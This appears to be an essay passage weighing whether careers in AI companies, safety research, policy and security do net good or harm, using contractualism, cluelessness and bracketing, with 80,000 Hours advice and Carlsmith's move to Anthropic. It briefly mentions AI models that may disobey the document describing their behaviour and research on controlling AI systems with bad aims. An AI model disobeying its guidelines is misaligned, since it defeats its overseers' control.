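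These standards apply more naturally to the engineer than to the safety researcher. Doctors sometimes kill patients by mistake, but that doesn't make medicine a harmful career. For AI, 80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI until people know how to build it safely. It allows exceptions here too, but thinks there is a strong moral case against someone doing a job they believe is harmful, even if another person would do it instead.

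### Joining a race that others want to run

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many people consider his job at an AI company "inherently unethical", whatever its results. He thinks joining would be wrong if everyone wished the race would stop, but he says many AI developers want to race and wouldn't stop if he did. He compares them to tigers, arguing that someone who fights off tigers in the wilderness hasn't betrayed them.

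This is a good answer to the charge that he is failing to do his share, but not to the charge that he is doing harm. The arms trader's competitors are also eager to sell, and if it is wrong to endanger people who never agreed to it, it is still wrong when others are eager to do the same.

Karnofsky's better defence is his forecast that the world would be in more danger if careful companies withdrew. Unlike the arms trader, who does nothing for the dictator's victims, he hopes to protect the same people his company puts at risk. Schindler could say something similar, but he made his factory less productive, whereas Karnofsky wants Anthropic to stay at the frontier. Karnofsky's defence therefore depends much more than Schindler's on whether the company makes people safer.

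The race may also mix the two kinds. Dario Amodei has since called on the industry to pace itself, while President Trump opposes controls. The more developers would truly prefer to slow down, the stronger the case for holding back together.

### What one could justify to each person

*Contractualism*, in the version developed by T. M. Scanlon, is the view that an act is wrong if one can't justify it to everyone it affects. In Scanlon's example, a technician is getting painful electric shocks in a television station during the World Cup final. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes and annoy millions of viewers, but none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his, so he should be rescued. Contractualists compare individual people's complaints and don't add up small ones.

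Rethink Priorities applies this to uncertain benefits by measuring how much an act improves each person's prospects. Suppose Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Someone can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average, while helping Amy would save only half a life, but Amy probably has the stronger claim to help.

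The same reasoning favours bed nets over most AI work.

| Option | People protected | Fall in each person's risk of death | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets for one year | 1,000 children | 3 in 1,000 | 3 |
| AI work that cuts extinction risk by one in a million | 8 billion | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| AI work that cuts it by one in 10,000 | 8 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| AI work that cuts it by one in 100 | 8 billion | 1 in 100 | 80 million |

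*Rough illustration, using the estimate for nets in the DRC and counting only people alive today.*

A contractualist would choose the nets over the first two AI projects, although those projects save far more lives on average. Including future generations doesn't change this, because any particular future person is so unlikely to exist that her claim counts for almost nothing.

Rethink Priorities concedes the main limit, shown in the last row, which is that contractualism favours AI work if the risk to people now alive is high enough and the work reduces it enough. One researcher is unlikely to reduce the risk that much, but a government or the whole field might. Contractualism can therefore justify a large public effort on AI safety even when a single donor should give to bed nets instead.

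The preference for nets also depends on knowing who will get them. Suppose a lifelong donor saves 80 children, but nobody can tell beforehand which of 100 million children her money will protect. Each child's risk then falls by less than one in a million, which gives each child a weaker claim to be helped than AI research gives everyone in the table's second row. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that most donations spread their benefits over a large pool, but still thinks nets are usually preferable. That view is most convincing once a charity has chosen which villages will receive the nets.

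A contractualist could instead compare what actually happens to people. A child who dies of malaria and a child who dies in an AI catastrophe then have equally strong complaints. The problem with this version is that the few people harmed by a vaccine could object to a vaccination programme that was in their interest when they joined it.

Contractualism may also give priority to preventing fates worse than death. Rethink Priorities thinks that cutting one person's risk of 50 years of torture from 0.02% to 0.01% could matter more than cutting another's risk of death from 20% to 10%. It doubts that this often favours AI work, because the risk of such a fate may be far smaller than in this example. It also finds it hard to imagine telling a child with malaria that a tiny change in that risk mattered more.

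## Choosing when no probability can be given

Most of the arguments so far have used odds such as 60/40 or 51/49. Some philosophers think nobody can justify odds like these for the long-run effects of a career, because the evidence supports 51% no better than 47% or 56%. If they are right, an AI career has no single expected value, and the objection becomes that nobody has good grounds for saying AI work helps at all. This is weaker than claiming that the work probably does harm, but defenders of AI careers can't answer it by pointing to the size of the stakes.

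### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves imagines someone helping an old lady across the road. This changes who is born later and so the rest of history, like the drive to the supermarket in the paralysis argument. The effects don't fade with time or cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to do one unit of good or one unit of harm, the total is typically about 80 units from zero. So nobody can be much more than 50% sure that helping the old lady will turn out for the best.

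Helping her still has the higher expected value. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. These possibilities cancel out, leaving only the foreseeable benefit. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is no problem for anyone who goes by expected value.

James Lenman objects that this reasoning treats two possibilities as equally likely merely because no evidence favours either, a rule that can lead to contradictions. For a book of unknown colour, the rule gives a one-in-two chance that it is red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a one-in-ten chance if the options are ten colours. Greaves replies that the rule needs limits but that nobody can do without it, since doctors rely on something like it when they interpret medical trials. *The Cluelessness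 Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks.

In *complex* cluelessness, there are specific reasons to expect an action's later effects to be good, other specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's main example is bed nets, because saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments rest on different facts, so nobody can assume they cancel out.

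Much AI work fits this description. RLHF let safety researchers start work on later problems sooner, but it also made chatbots easier to sell. Licensing large training runs makes them easier to inspect, but it also concentrates power. The benefit and the harm aren't symmetric in either case, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### A range instead of a number

A person who can't weigh such reasons can hold an *imprecise probability*, a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose a researcher thinks the chance that an AI career does good is anywhere from 40% to 65%, and that the possible good and the possible harm are the same size, *M*. The career's expected value is then −0.2*M* at 40% and +0.3*M* at 65%. On the usual view, one option is better than another only if it is at least as good at every probability in the range. The AI career is worse than doing nothing at 40% and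 better at 65%, so it ranks neither above nor below doing nothing. Making *M* a thousand times larger doesn't change this, because the range still includes both gains and losses.

Taking the midpoint, 52.5%, doesn't help because it is as arbitrary as any other number. If she had put the top of the range at 59% instead of 65%, the midpoint would be 49.5% and the career would look harmful.

The AI career and doing nothing aren't equally good either. If they were, any small advantage would settle the choice, just as an extra dollar settles a choice between two identical jobs. Suppose the career also lets her make a donation certain to do 0.01*M* of good. At a known 50% chance of helping, the donation would make the career better than doing nothing. With the range, the career's value would still be between −0.19*M* and +0.31*M*, which includes zero. The donation would have to do at least 0.2*M*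 of good to settle the choice.

For the same reason, a sure benefit of 0.01*M* from bed nets doesn't rank above the AI career. A range of probabilities can stop someone from concluding that AI work is better, but it doesn't show that health work is better.

Greaves compares several rules for choosing. A permissive rule allows any option that no other option beats throughout the range, so the researcher may take the AI career or do nothing. A strict rule allows only an option that comes out best throughout the range, so it permits neither choice. Greaves thinks both rules fail to explain why people find these decisions so uncomfortable, since people are happy to pick at random between two equally good things. She finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate which options are allowed, although the person still has to choose one. In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen (2020) argues that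 the permissive rule is plausible and conflicts with many of effective altruists' rankings of causes.

A commenter on *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* pointed out that the essay confused a low probability with no definite probability. If AI safety work is barely more likely to help than harm, it can make sense to hedge by spreading careers across several causes, as the essay recommends. But if nobody can say whether it helps, there is no more reason to support it than to support its opposite. The author agreed and said he was closer to having no idea whether it helps. He leant towards work with short chains of cause and effect, such as looking after one's family or local animals, but admitted he might be clueless about that too.

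### Possibilities nobody has thought of

The range may have to be wide because people haven't thought of some possibilities at all and know others only in outline. For example, "humans keep control of AI" covers both a flourishing civilisation and a cruel one.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) summarises an argument from this *unawareness* that DiGiovanni developed in a series of essays in 2025. He thinks that anyone who prefers one action to another for the good of everyone, everywhere, needs a reason to expect that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the possible consequences would prefer it too. People who understand the consequences too vaguely have no such reason. He thinks people's understanding is too vague for every pair of actions, so concern for everyone's good never favours one action over another. People can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion.

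Unawareness widens the range, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the considerations a researcher knows about give an AI project 60/40 odds of helping, but she thinks there is a 30% chance that something she hasn't thought of will decide the result. The project's overall chance of helping is then 42% (70% of 60%) plus 30% of its chance of helping in the unforeseen cases. This total is above 50% only if the project would help in at least 27% of those cases. If the known odds are only 51/49, it would have to help in about 48% of them. A 60/40 estimate can therefore survive much more ignorance than a 51/49 estimate can.

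William MacAskill and others reply that unknown effects should cancel, as they do in simple cluelessness, because nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this is no reason to assume they balance exactly, and that each newly discovered consideration is evidence about those still to be found. One reader thought this refuted DiGiovanni's view, since people who have such evidence can correct their estimates and act on them. DiGiovanni replied that the evidence suggests corrections in several directions, and that it is unclear what they add up to.

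He also cites past cases in which effective altruists discovered a consideration that made something apparently beneficial look harmful. The 2017 grant to OpenAI, which may have sped up AI, is a possible example. But people who want to reduce AI risk now know about that danger and can look for it. Past mistakes are a reason to be less confident in any estimate, but people can also learn from them and make better estimates.

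### Bracketing

Many people feel that if nobody can judge an action's distant effects, we should set those effects aside and decide by its other effects. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni et al., 2025) turns this intuition into a theory. The paper illustrates it with a choice, taken from Mogensen, between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

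In their example, saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity runs out of resources and +50 if it doesn't. The chance of running out is 30% after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 30% to 80% after a donation for bed nets, because the population may grow.

| Donation | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future generations | Total |
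|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −70 to +5 | −60 to +15 |
| Make-A-Wish | 0 | 1 | +5 | +6 |

*Expected values in the example of Kollin and colleagues.*

The totals don't show which donation is better, because 6 lies between −60 and 15. Bracketing bases the decision only on the largest group of beneficiaries for whom one option is clearly better. Here that group is the two children, for whom the nets are better by 10 to 1, so the decision leaves out the effects on future generations.

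The same steps can favour bed nets over an AI career. Suppose the 40% to 65% range applies to the career's effects on everyone, now and in the future.

1. For the children who would get the nets, the nets are clearly better, since they lower each child's risk of death far more than one AI researcher could raise or lower it.
2. For any group made up only of other people, nobody can say whether the AI career would help or harm.
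3. A few of these people can join the children's group without changing its verdict. If too many join, the possible effects of the AI career outweigh those of the nets and the comparison becomes unclear.
4. Every group that is as large as it can be without becoming unclear therefore includes many of the children, and every such group favours the nets.

Hedden, whom Kollin and colleagues quote, rejects this kind of reasoning. He argues that when nobody can say which option is better for one person, a small benefit to someone else doesn't decide the matter, because "there was no tie to be broken." Kollin and colleagues reply that this begs the question. They hold that beneficiaries about whom we are clueless give no reason for or against either option, so the small benefit has nothing to outweigh. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, a response to DiGiovanni, similarly holds that people can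 choose rationally from impartial motives even if they can't compare total consequences.

### How the grouping can change the answer

Setting aside each person about whom we are clueless, one at a time, can lead us to choose the plan that saves fewer people. Suppose plan A saves ten people in one of two villages and one person elsewhere, while plan B saves twenty people in the other village. The weather will determine which village each plan reaches, and nobody can put a probability on it. Plan B saves twenty people and plan A eleven, whatever the weather. But nobody can say which plan is better for either village on its own, so we would set aside both villages and choose plan A for the sake of the one person elsewhere. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups, which keeps the two villages together.

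Their preferred method, bracketing, doesn't always give an answer. Suppose one set of people will be born in the 22nd century if a donor chooses nets, and a different set if she chooses AI work. Suppose also that nobody can say which set would have more happiness in total. If a good life is a benefit to the person who lives it, everyone in the first set is better off if she chooses nets, and everyone in the second if she chooses AI work. Some of the largest groups then favour nets and others favour AI work, so bracketing doesn't decide between the two options.

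She can avoid this by grouping effects by place and time instead of by person. Someone will live in a given part of 22nd-century Africa whichever option she chooses, and she can't say which option makes things better there, so she sets that place aside, and nets are again the better choice. Kollin and colleagues suggest that places and times may suit their theory better, but people, not places, benefit from good lives. DiGiovanni himself has objected that it seems arbitrary how one groups the effects one can weigh up.

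Bracketing can also rank options in a circle. Suppose career A does two units of good for people now, B does one and C does none. C is certain to do at least eight units more than A for future people, but nobody can say how B compares with either of them on that count. Bracketing then ranks A above B and B above C because of their effects now, but C above A because C's known advantage for future people is larger than A's advantage now. Someone who follows these rankings might pay to switch from C to B, from B to A and from A back to C, and end up where she started with less money.

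Kollin and colleagues answer that she should choose a whole plan in advance and rule out any plan that ends in a sure loss. They aren't confident that this is the best version of their theory, partly because it may not tell people to gather information when they clearly should. That would be a serious gap for anyone considering AI work, where it can be very valuable to learn first whether the work would do net good or harm.

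Bracketing also doesn't excuse anyone from thinking about side effects that are easier to foresee. In the meat-eater problem, for example, if a donor can't weigh a child's life against the suffering of farmed fish, the children's interests count in favour of bed nets and the fish's interests count against them.

### The case for a best guess

People have to choose a career whether or not they can name a probability. The AI researcher Nate Soares, whom DiGiovanni quotes, says that when people act, "we still have to cash out our uncertainty." Someone who turns down an AI job because its effects are unknowable is also making a bet, and she may as well make the best one she can. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give her a reason to prefer one option over the other. This is true, but she has some evidence, and a best guess at least uses it.

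Gregory Lewis argues that such guesses are better than nothing, because forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions. DiGiovanni doubts that this skill extends to superintelligent AI or space settlement, where nobody has been able to check a forecast. Forecasters' record therefore supports guesses about an AI law's effects over five years much better than guesses about its effects over a million years.

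Refusing to rank options can also lead to avoidable losses. Suppose a researcher can't rank an AI job against a health job. She gives up a health job that comes with a $1,000 donation to charity in order to take the AI job, then leaves the AI job for the same health job without the donation. Each move was permissible because she ranked neither option above the other, but together they lost the charity $1,000. DiGiovanni replies that this argument assumes she must ignore her earlier choices. If she may consider them, she can refuse the second move because she has already given up the same job with the donation.

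Greaves accepts that the sceptics may be right that a rational person should simply settle on a probability. She points out that people choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children face conflicting reasons with no clear way to weigh them, and most manage without much distress. DiGiovanni thinks everyday choices are different because people understand how they work and have often made similar ones successfully. But a government deciding whether to go to war, another of Greaves's examples, may have neither advantage, yet few people would say it has no reason to prefer peace.

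One can also accept ranges but deny that the range for AI work includes harm. Greaves and MacAskill argued in 2021 that any reasonable probability would imply that work on AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. If so, the work does good on average throughout the range. But at $5,500 per life, bed nets save about 0.018 lives per $100, so the low end of the range for AI work could be above their minimum and still below bed nets. Kollin and colleagues think Greaves and MacAskill are too confident even about the minimum, since efforts to prevent a catastrophe can backfire. For example, reducing nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

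### Judging both careers by people alive today

Cluelessness about long-run effects counts against bed nets as much as against AI work, so anyone who sets those effects aside for one must also do so for the other.

Counting only people alive today strengthens the case for bed nets, but it can also strengthen the case for AI work, because an AI catastrophe could kill them. One student estimated that a career in AI safety research, if certain to help, would do as much good for people alive today as donating about $450,000 a year to GiveWell's charities. The table shows how his estimate changes with different probability ranges, assuming that harm would be as large as benefit.

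| Chance of helping people alive today | Equivalent yearly donation |
|---|---|
| 40% to 65% | −$90,000 to +$135,000 |
| 50% to 65% | $0 to +$135,000 |
| 55% to 65% | +$45,000 to +$135,000 |

In the first two rows, a person who would otherwise donate $11,000 a year can't rank the AI career above or below that donation. In the third, the career does more good at every probability in the range. On these figures, the career does more good than the donation whenever the lowest probability in the range is above about 51.2%. The student later withdrew some of his inputs, so the exact threshold isn't reliable, but the example shows that bracketing doesn't always favour global health.

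A defender of bed nets can reply that even the next 20 years of AI are too unfamiliar to rule out a 45% chance of helping. That may be true of research that could lead a company to release a dangerous model sooner. It is less plausible for a rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, because officials can see within a few years whether companies comply and whether the reports lead to repairs.

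## Choosing AI roles that are unlikely to backfire

An official who checks companies' incident reports and an engineer who trains larger models both work in AI, but the engineer is much more likely to speed up the development of a dangerous model. Someone who worries that an AI career could do net harm can therefore reduce that risk by choosing their role carefully.

The table rates nine kinds of job by how likely a typical worker is to do each of three kinds of harm. The first is speeding up AI, including through capability spillovers. The second is false reassurance, which means making a company too confident in its model or the public too confident in the company. The third is provoking a race or helping the wrong people gain power.

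| Job | Speeding up AI | False reassurance | Races and misplaced power | Who controls the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research at a frontier company | High (disputed) | Low | High | The company |
| Business or communications there | High | High | Medium | The company |
| Alignment research there | Medium (disputed) | High (disputed) | Medium | The company |
| Alignment research elsewhere | Medium (disputed) | Medium | Medium | Anyone who reads it |
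| Information security | Low | Low | Medium (disputed) | The company |
| Independent evaluation | Low | Medium | Low | The evaluator, if free to publish |
| Government institute | Low | Medium | Medium | Ministers and officials |
| Policy research | Low | Low | Medium (disputed) | Lawmakers and officials |
| Public advocacy | Low | Low | High (disputed) | Voters and politicians |

*Rough judgments about a typical job of each kind. "Disputed" means that well-informed people disagree strongly.*

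### Why the ratings differ

Capabilities researchers speed up AI on purpose. 80,000 Hours thinks the people who scale up models with more computing power and data speed it up the most. Fine-tuning a finished model or building applications does less to advance the next generation of models, although better products attract investment. A stronger model also gives rivals a reason to try to catch up. Salespeople and fundraisers bring in the money for larger models, and communications staff work to make the company look good.

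An alignment researcher at a frontier company can study the best models and help put her method into the product. Ben Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, stressed the importance of putting methods into use in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), because an idea does little good if nobody works out how to use it. But managers decide whether her work delays a release or brings it forward, and the company can point to her when legislators ask about safety. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues against taking any job at these companies, partly because a binding agreement may stop a researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere. Todd traces much of this disagreement to how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who think alignment research is hopeless want an indefinite pause, while those who expect humanity to survive are more in favor of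 working at the companies.

An alignment researcher at a nonprofit or university lends AI companies less credibility than an employee does, and can choose problems that companies neglect. Todd gives the example of Redwood Research, which helped pioneer research on controlling AI systems that may have bad aims. But any company can use a published method in its products, so the researcher's work can speed up AI development about as much as an employee's.

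Information security is probably the safest kind of job inside a frontier company. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however irresponsible the company is. Security staff add little to what a model can do, and they protect it from thieves who would use it without safeguards. The main dispute is about concentration of power, because a model that nobody can steal or sabotage stays under the control of a few people.

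Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and don't have to sell the models themselves. Their results can delay the release of a model that fails, but can also make people too confident in one that passes. Evaluations can also cause harm directly, as the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026 showed.

Government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also do research without a product to sell. They can't match company salaries, so they find it harder to recruit, and one more good applicant probably makes a bigger difference there. The main danger is that a minister could tell an institute to vouch for a favoured company or help the country win an AI race.

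Researchers at think tanks have even less say over what governments do with their proposals. They can reduce the danger by working on measures that shift little power, such as incident reporting. The rating is disputed because Karnofsky gives almost any policy work nearly even odds of doing good or harm.

Campaigners have the least control over how their messages are used, because politicians can treat a warning about AI as a reason to race or use it to attack the other party. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* argues that public messages about AI may be especially effective now, before opinion divides along party lines. The November elections suggest that opinion may already be starting to divide.

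### The cost of caution

A job that is unlikely to do harm may also do less good. Suppose role A has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm, while role B has a 75% chance of doing 4 units of good and a 25% chance of doing 4 units of harm. Role A might be alignment research at a frontier company, and role B a job in security.

| Role | Expected value | Value if harm counts double | Value under the squaring rule |
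|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 units, 60/40 | 2 | −2 | −2.8 |
| B: 4 units, 75/25 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A with stakes of 100 units | 20 | −20 | −28 |

*Invented numbers.*

Both roles have an expected value of 2, so someone who cares only about expected value can take either. Someone who gives harm extra weight, either because she is averse to risk or because she thinks causing harm is worse than failing to help, should take B, and she loses no expected value by doing so.

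If A's stakes were ten times larger, she would still choose B, and would then give up 18 units of expected good by being cautious. B is also only just acceptable under the squaring rule. If its true odds were 70/30 instead of 75/25, she should turn it down too, and nobody can tell those odds apart for a real job.

If all the careful people took jobs like B, the companies would fill their safety teams with less careful people, which could also do harm. Todd says it would be "a pretty scary world" if no one who worries about safety worked at any of the top companies, though he doubts that many people can improve a company they think is reckless.

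### What 80,000 Hours recommends

80,000 Hours rewrote its review of jobs at frontier AI companies in 2024 because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working at these companies. As of September 2026, the review's last listed substantial update was in August 2024, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause or the break-ins of 2026. But the organisation's general view seems not to have changed. The review concluded that "it's complicated", and Todd gave the same short answer in May 2026.

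The review warns most people off jobs that mainly make a company more successful. It recommends considering alignment and interpretability research, some governance work, information security, and jobs writing the rules for releasing models safely. The job title isn't always a good guide. For example, 80,000 Hours is wary of operations jobs in general but thinks that coordinating a safety team with the rest of the company is often helpful.

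The skills and contacts a junior employee gains may matter more than her direct contribution. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could sometimes justify a slightly harmful job early in a career, but it distrusts the argument because people can use it to excuse unethical work. It advises looking hard for another way to learn the same skills, such as a job at a company that builds medical AI without advancing the frontier.

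An applicant should judge a company by actions that commit substantial resources, such as large spending on safety, rather than by what its staff say, because they tend to believe in the company. This is hard to do from outside. OpenAI's promise of computing power to its superalignment team looked like such an action until the team's requests for chips were turned down.

The people best suited to these jobs understand the risks well, question the effects of their own work and can keep sensitive information secure. They are less affected than most by money and social pressure, and are ready to quit. Applicants will find the last two qualities hardest to judge in themselves. Todd says people who disagree with a company's mission tend to last only a couple of years.

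80,000 Hours also has an indirect conflict of interest. It discloses that Karnofsky, who has family ties to Anthropic, co-founded its largest funder.

### Eleven anonymous advisers

While preparing the first version of the review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers in full in *Anonymous advice*. Three strongly opposed taking such jobs, four were fairly open to it, and the other four mostly thought it depended on the work. This count is poor evidence about expert opinion as a whole, because 80,000 Hours deliberately asked people with a range of views and half didn't answer. The replies also predate GPT-4's release in March 2023.

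One opponent compared the companies to businesses pulling an asteroid towards Earth for profit. Another argued that some safety problems need time more than they need better models. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI and 10 years with it, and humanity has only five years between inventing AGI and destroying itself. Researchers can solve half the problem in those five years, so they must spend ten years on the other half before AGI arrives. Anyone who brings AGI closer reduces the time available for that earlier work.

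An adviser on the other side thought one more researcher makes almost no difference. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so another would add only 1/6,000 to the total. An opponent replied, in effect, that the best researchers are responsible for much of the progress.

Both could be right, because they have different people in mind. If 6,000 equally productive researchers drive progress, each year of one person's work brings powerful AI about an hour and a half closer. If there are 1,000 safety researchers, each then has an hour and a half less to work, or about two months in total. A junior engineer can make up for that if each year of capabilities work lets her do at least two extra months of safety research later. A researcher 100 times as productive as the average would take almost 17 years of work from the safety field for each year of her own, and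 could hardly ever make up for it.

One of the advisers encouraged junior people to take technical jobs but warned against fundraising and hyping a company's results, because this work speeds up the whole company and teaches little useful for safety. Another would support taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety, but only in a very senior post.

A third adviser would accept capabilities work by someone who improves trust between the leading companies. The adviser's rough standard was that this person should honestly reduce, by about 1%, one company's estimate of the chance that a rival will betray it. Nobody could measure this, but the adviser had a simpler rule, that people who can't judge such effects should stay out of capabilities research.

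### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

At the end of October 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, where he had led a team studying AI risk, to join Anthropic and help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He explained the decision and listed the arguments against it in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

He accepts that the greatest danger probably comes from models that disobey such a document, which no wording can prevent. But he thinks a model could also cause a catastrophe while obeying a badly written one, and that the wording could affect how easily people misuse AI to gain power. He also thought he was especially well placed to help, and wanted to see the AI industry from the inside after studying it from a distance.

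Carlsmith believes that Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like. He doesn't think his choice to work there depends on this, because someone can do good inside a company that does harm overall.

He accepts many of the critics' points. He thinks there is at least a 10% chance that the technology Anthropic and others are building will destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits don't justify the risk. In his view, only the prospect that someone else will build it anyway could justify trying. He admits that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on safety, and that his joining could lead others to trust the company too much.

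His job probably does less than most to speed up AI, although making Claude better behaved also makes it a better product. The risk of false reassurance is greater for him than for an unknown engineer, because people know him for his warnings. Publishing his doubts was a good way to reduce this risk, but a legislator who hears that he joined Anthropic may never read them.

One reader called Carlsmith's post "a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and said he should campaign for an international treaty instead. By that reader's count, 16 people disagreed with the comment and three agreed, but more people also disagreed than agreed with Carlsmith's post. Another reader thought Carlsmith found the objections weaker than the critic did. The suggestion of a treaty campaign is still a fair challenge, because Carlsmith says he might do more good elsewhere but doesn't explain how he weighed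 the alternatives.

Other readers criticised Carlsmith for accepting shares in the company. One asked how he could help judge whether Claude was safe if he stood to lose a large sum by saying it wasn't. Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He still planned to take them, partly to donate and partly for his own security, freedom and family, but said he might give them up later.

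### Which precautions help

Nobody seems to have tested whether precautions keep people from doing harm in AI jobs, but we can work out what each precaution could prevent.

The *Addendum to the post* advises people who are about to start a project to write down what would make them want to leave, and to show the list to someone they trust. Todd also recommends making written commitments to friends, because people's standards can slip gradually. The blogger lovkush argues that worried employees at frontier companies have a duty to publish their limits regularly.

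Suppose any harm in role A builds up evenly and the worker finds out halfway through whether she is doing harm. If she leaves when she finds that she is, she does 5 units of harm instead of 10. This doubles the role's expected value to 4 and raises its value under the squaring rule from −2.8 to 0.4. If there is a 50% chance that she finds an excuse to stay, the expected value is only 3. Leaving also can't undo harm from a method she has already published.

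A condition for leaving a job works best if other people can check whether it has been met. Someone who promises to leave "if the company becomes reckless" can easily find a reason why it hasn't. Someone at Anthropic who had promised to reconsider their job if the company dropped its pledge to pause would have had to decide in February 2026. Carlsmith gave one fairly clear condition when he said he would consider it a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write in public as much as he wanted. He gave no equally clear condition about Anthropic's conduct.

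Even people in senior safety jobs find this difficult. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned that month. In a letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

**Savings.** A person can act on her conditions for leaving only if she can afford to quit. If she spends $100,000 a year and saves $150,000 a year, two years in the job will pay for three years without one. Saving has no downside for the world, so it is one of the easiest precautions to recommend. She should keep the money outside the company, or she may be least able to leave when the company is in trouble.

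**Refusing or donating equity.** Refusing shares makes a person's warnings more believable. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, two months before he would have received his first shares. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That makes his warning hard to dismiss as marketing.

But someone who turns down $1 million in shares gives up enough money to save about 180 lives through bed nets. Donating the shares keeps that benefit but removes only part of the conflict of interest, because her favourite charities still lose money if the share price falls. They can lose even more if the company matches her gift. An Anthropic employee said that the company adds three shares for each one that some early staff donate, so the charities have four times as much at stake.

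Another employee doubted that his shares affected his judgment much, and thought his friends, status and secure job influenced it more. He may be right, but people are poor judges of what biases them. The case for refusing shares is strongest for people who help decide whether a model is safe, and much weaker for someone who repairs filters. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, selling shares as soon as the rules allow is a reasonable compromise.

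**Friends outside the company**

Several advisers warned that people who join AI companies may come to share their colleagues' views without hearing a good argument for them. New recruits often hope to influence the company instead, but employees can't all change their colleagues more than their colleagues change them. A recruit with 1,000 colleagues should expect their own views to change more than the company's.

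80,000 Hours advises people who work at AI companies to talk regularly with some people whose income doesn't depend on the company's success. Friends in AI safety may not be enough, since many of them also work at AI companies or live with people who do. One adviser preferred that researchers spend some of their careers at companies and some at nonprofits or universities. This is harder than keeping up friendships, but it also gives researchers other places to work if they decide to leave a company.

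Some of the advisers objected more to publishing capabilities advances than to making them. Before publishing, a researcher can ask a few careful people whether her method would help others build stronger models, and withhold it if so. At role A's odds, this review is worthwhile if the share of the harm it removes is more than 1.5 times the share of the benefit it removes. For example, removing half the harm and a fifth of the benefit raises the expected value from 2 to 2.8, while removing half of both lowers it to 1. At role B's odds, the share of harm removed must be more than three times the share of benefit removed, so review is most useful for the riskiest work.

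Secrecy prevents less harm when a researcher works at an AI company. It keeps her method from rivals, but her employer can still use the method to build a stronger model. Secrecy also stops other companies from using her safety results.

Before starting a project, a researcher can take an afternoon to write an explanation of how past safety work went wrong. This may show her that she is about to repeat a known mistake, though it can't warn her about a danger nobody has thought of. It also helps only if it affects what she works on. For example, if RLHF worries her because it made chatbots easier to sell, she could study failures that customers don't notice.
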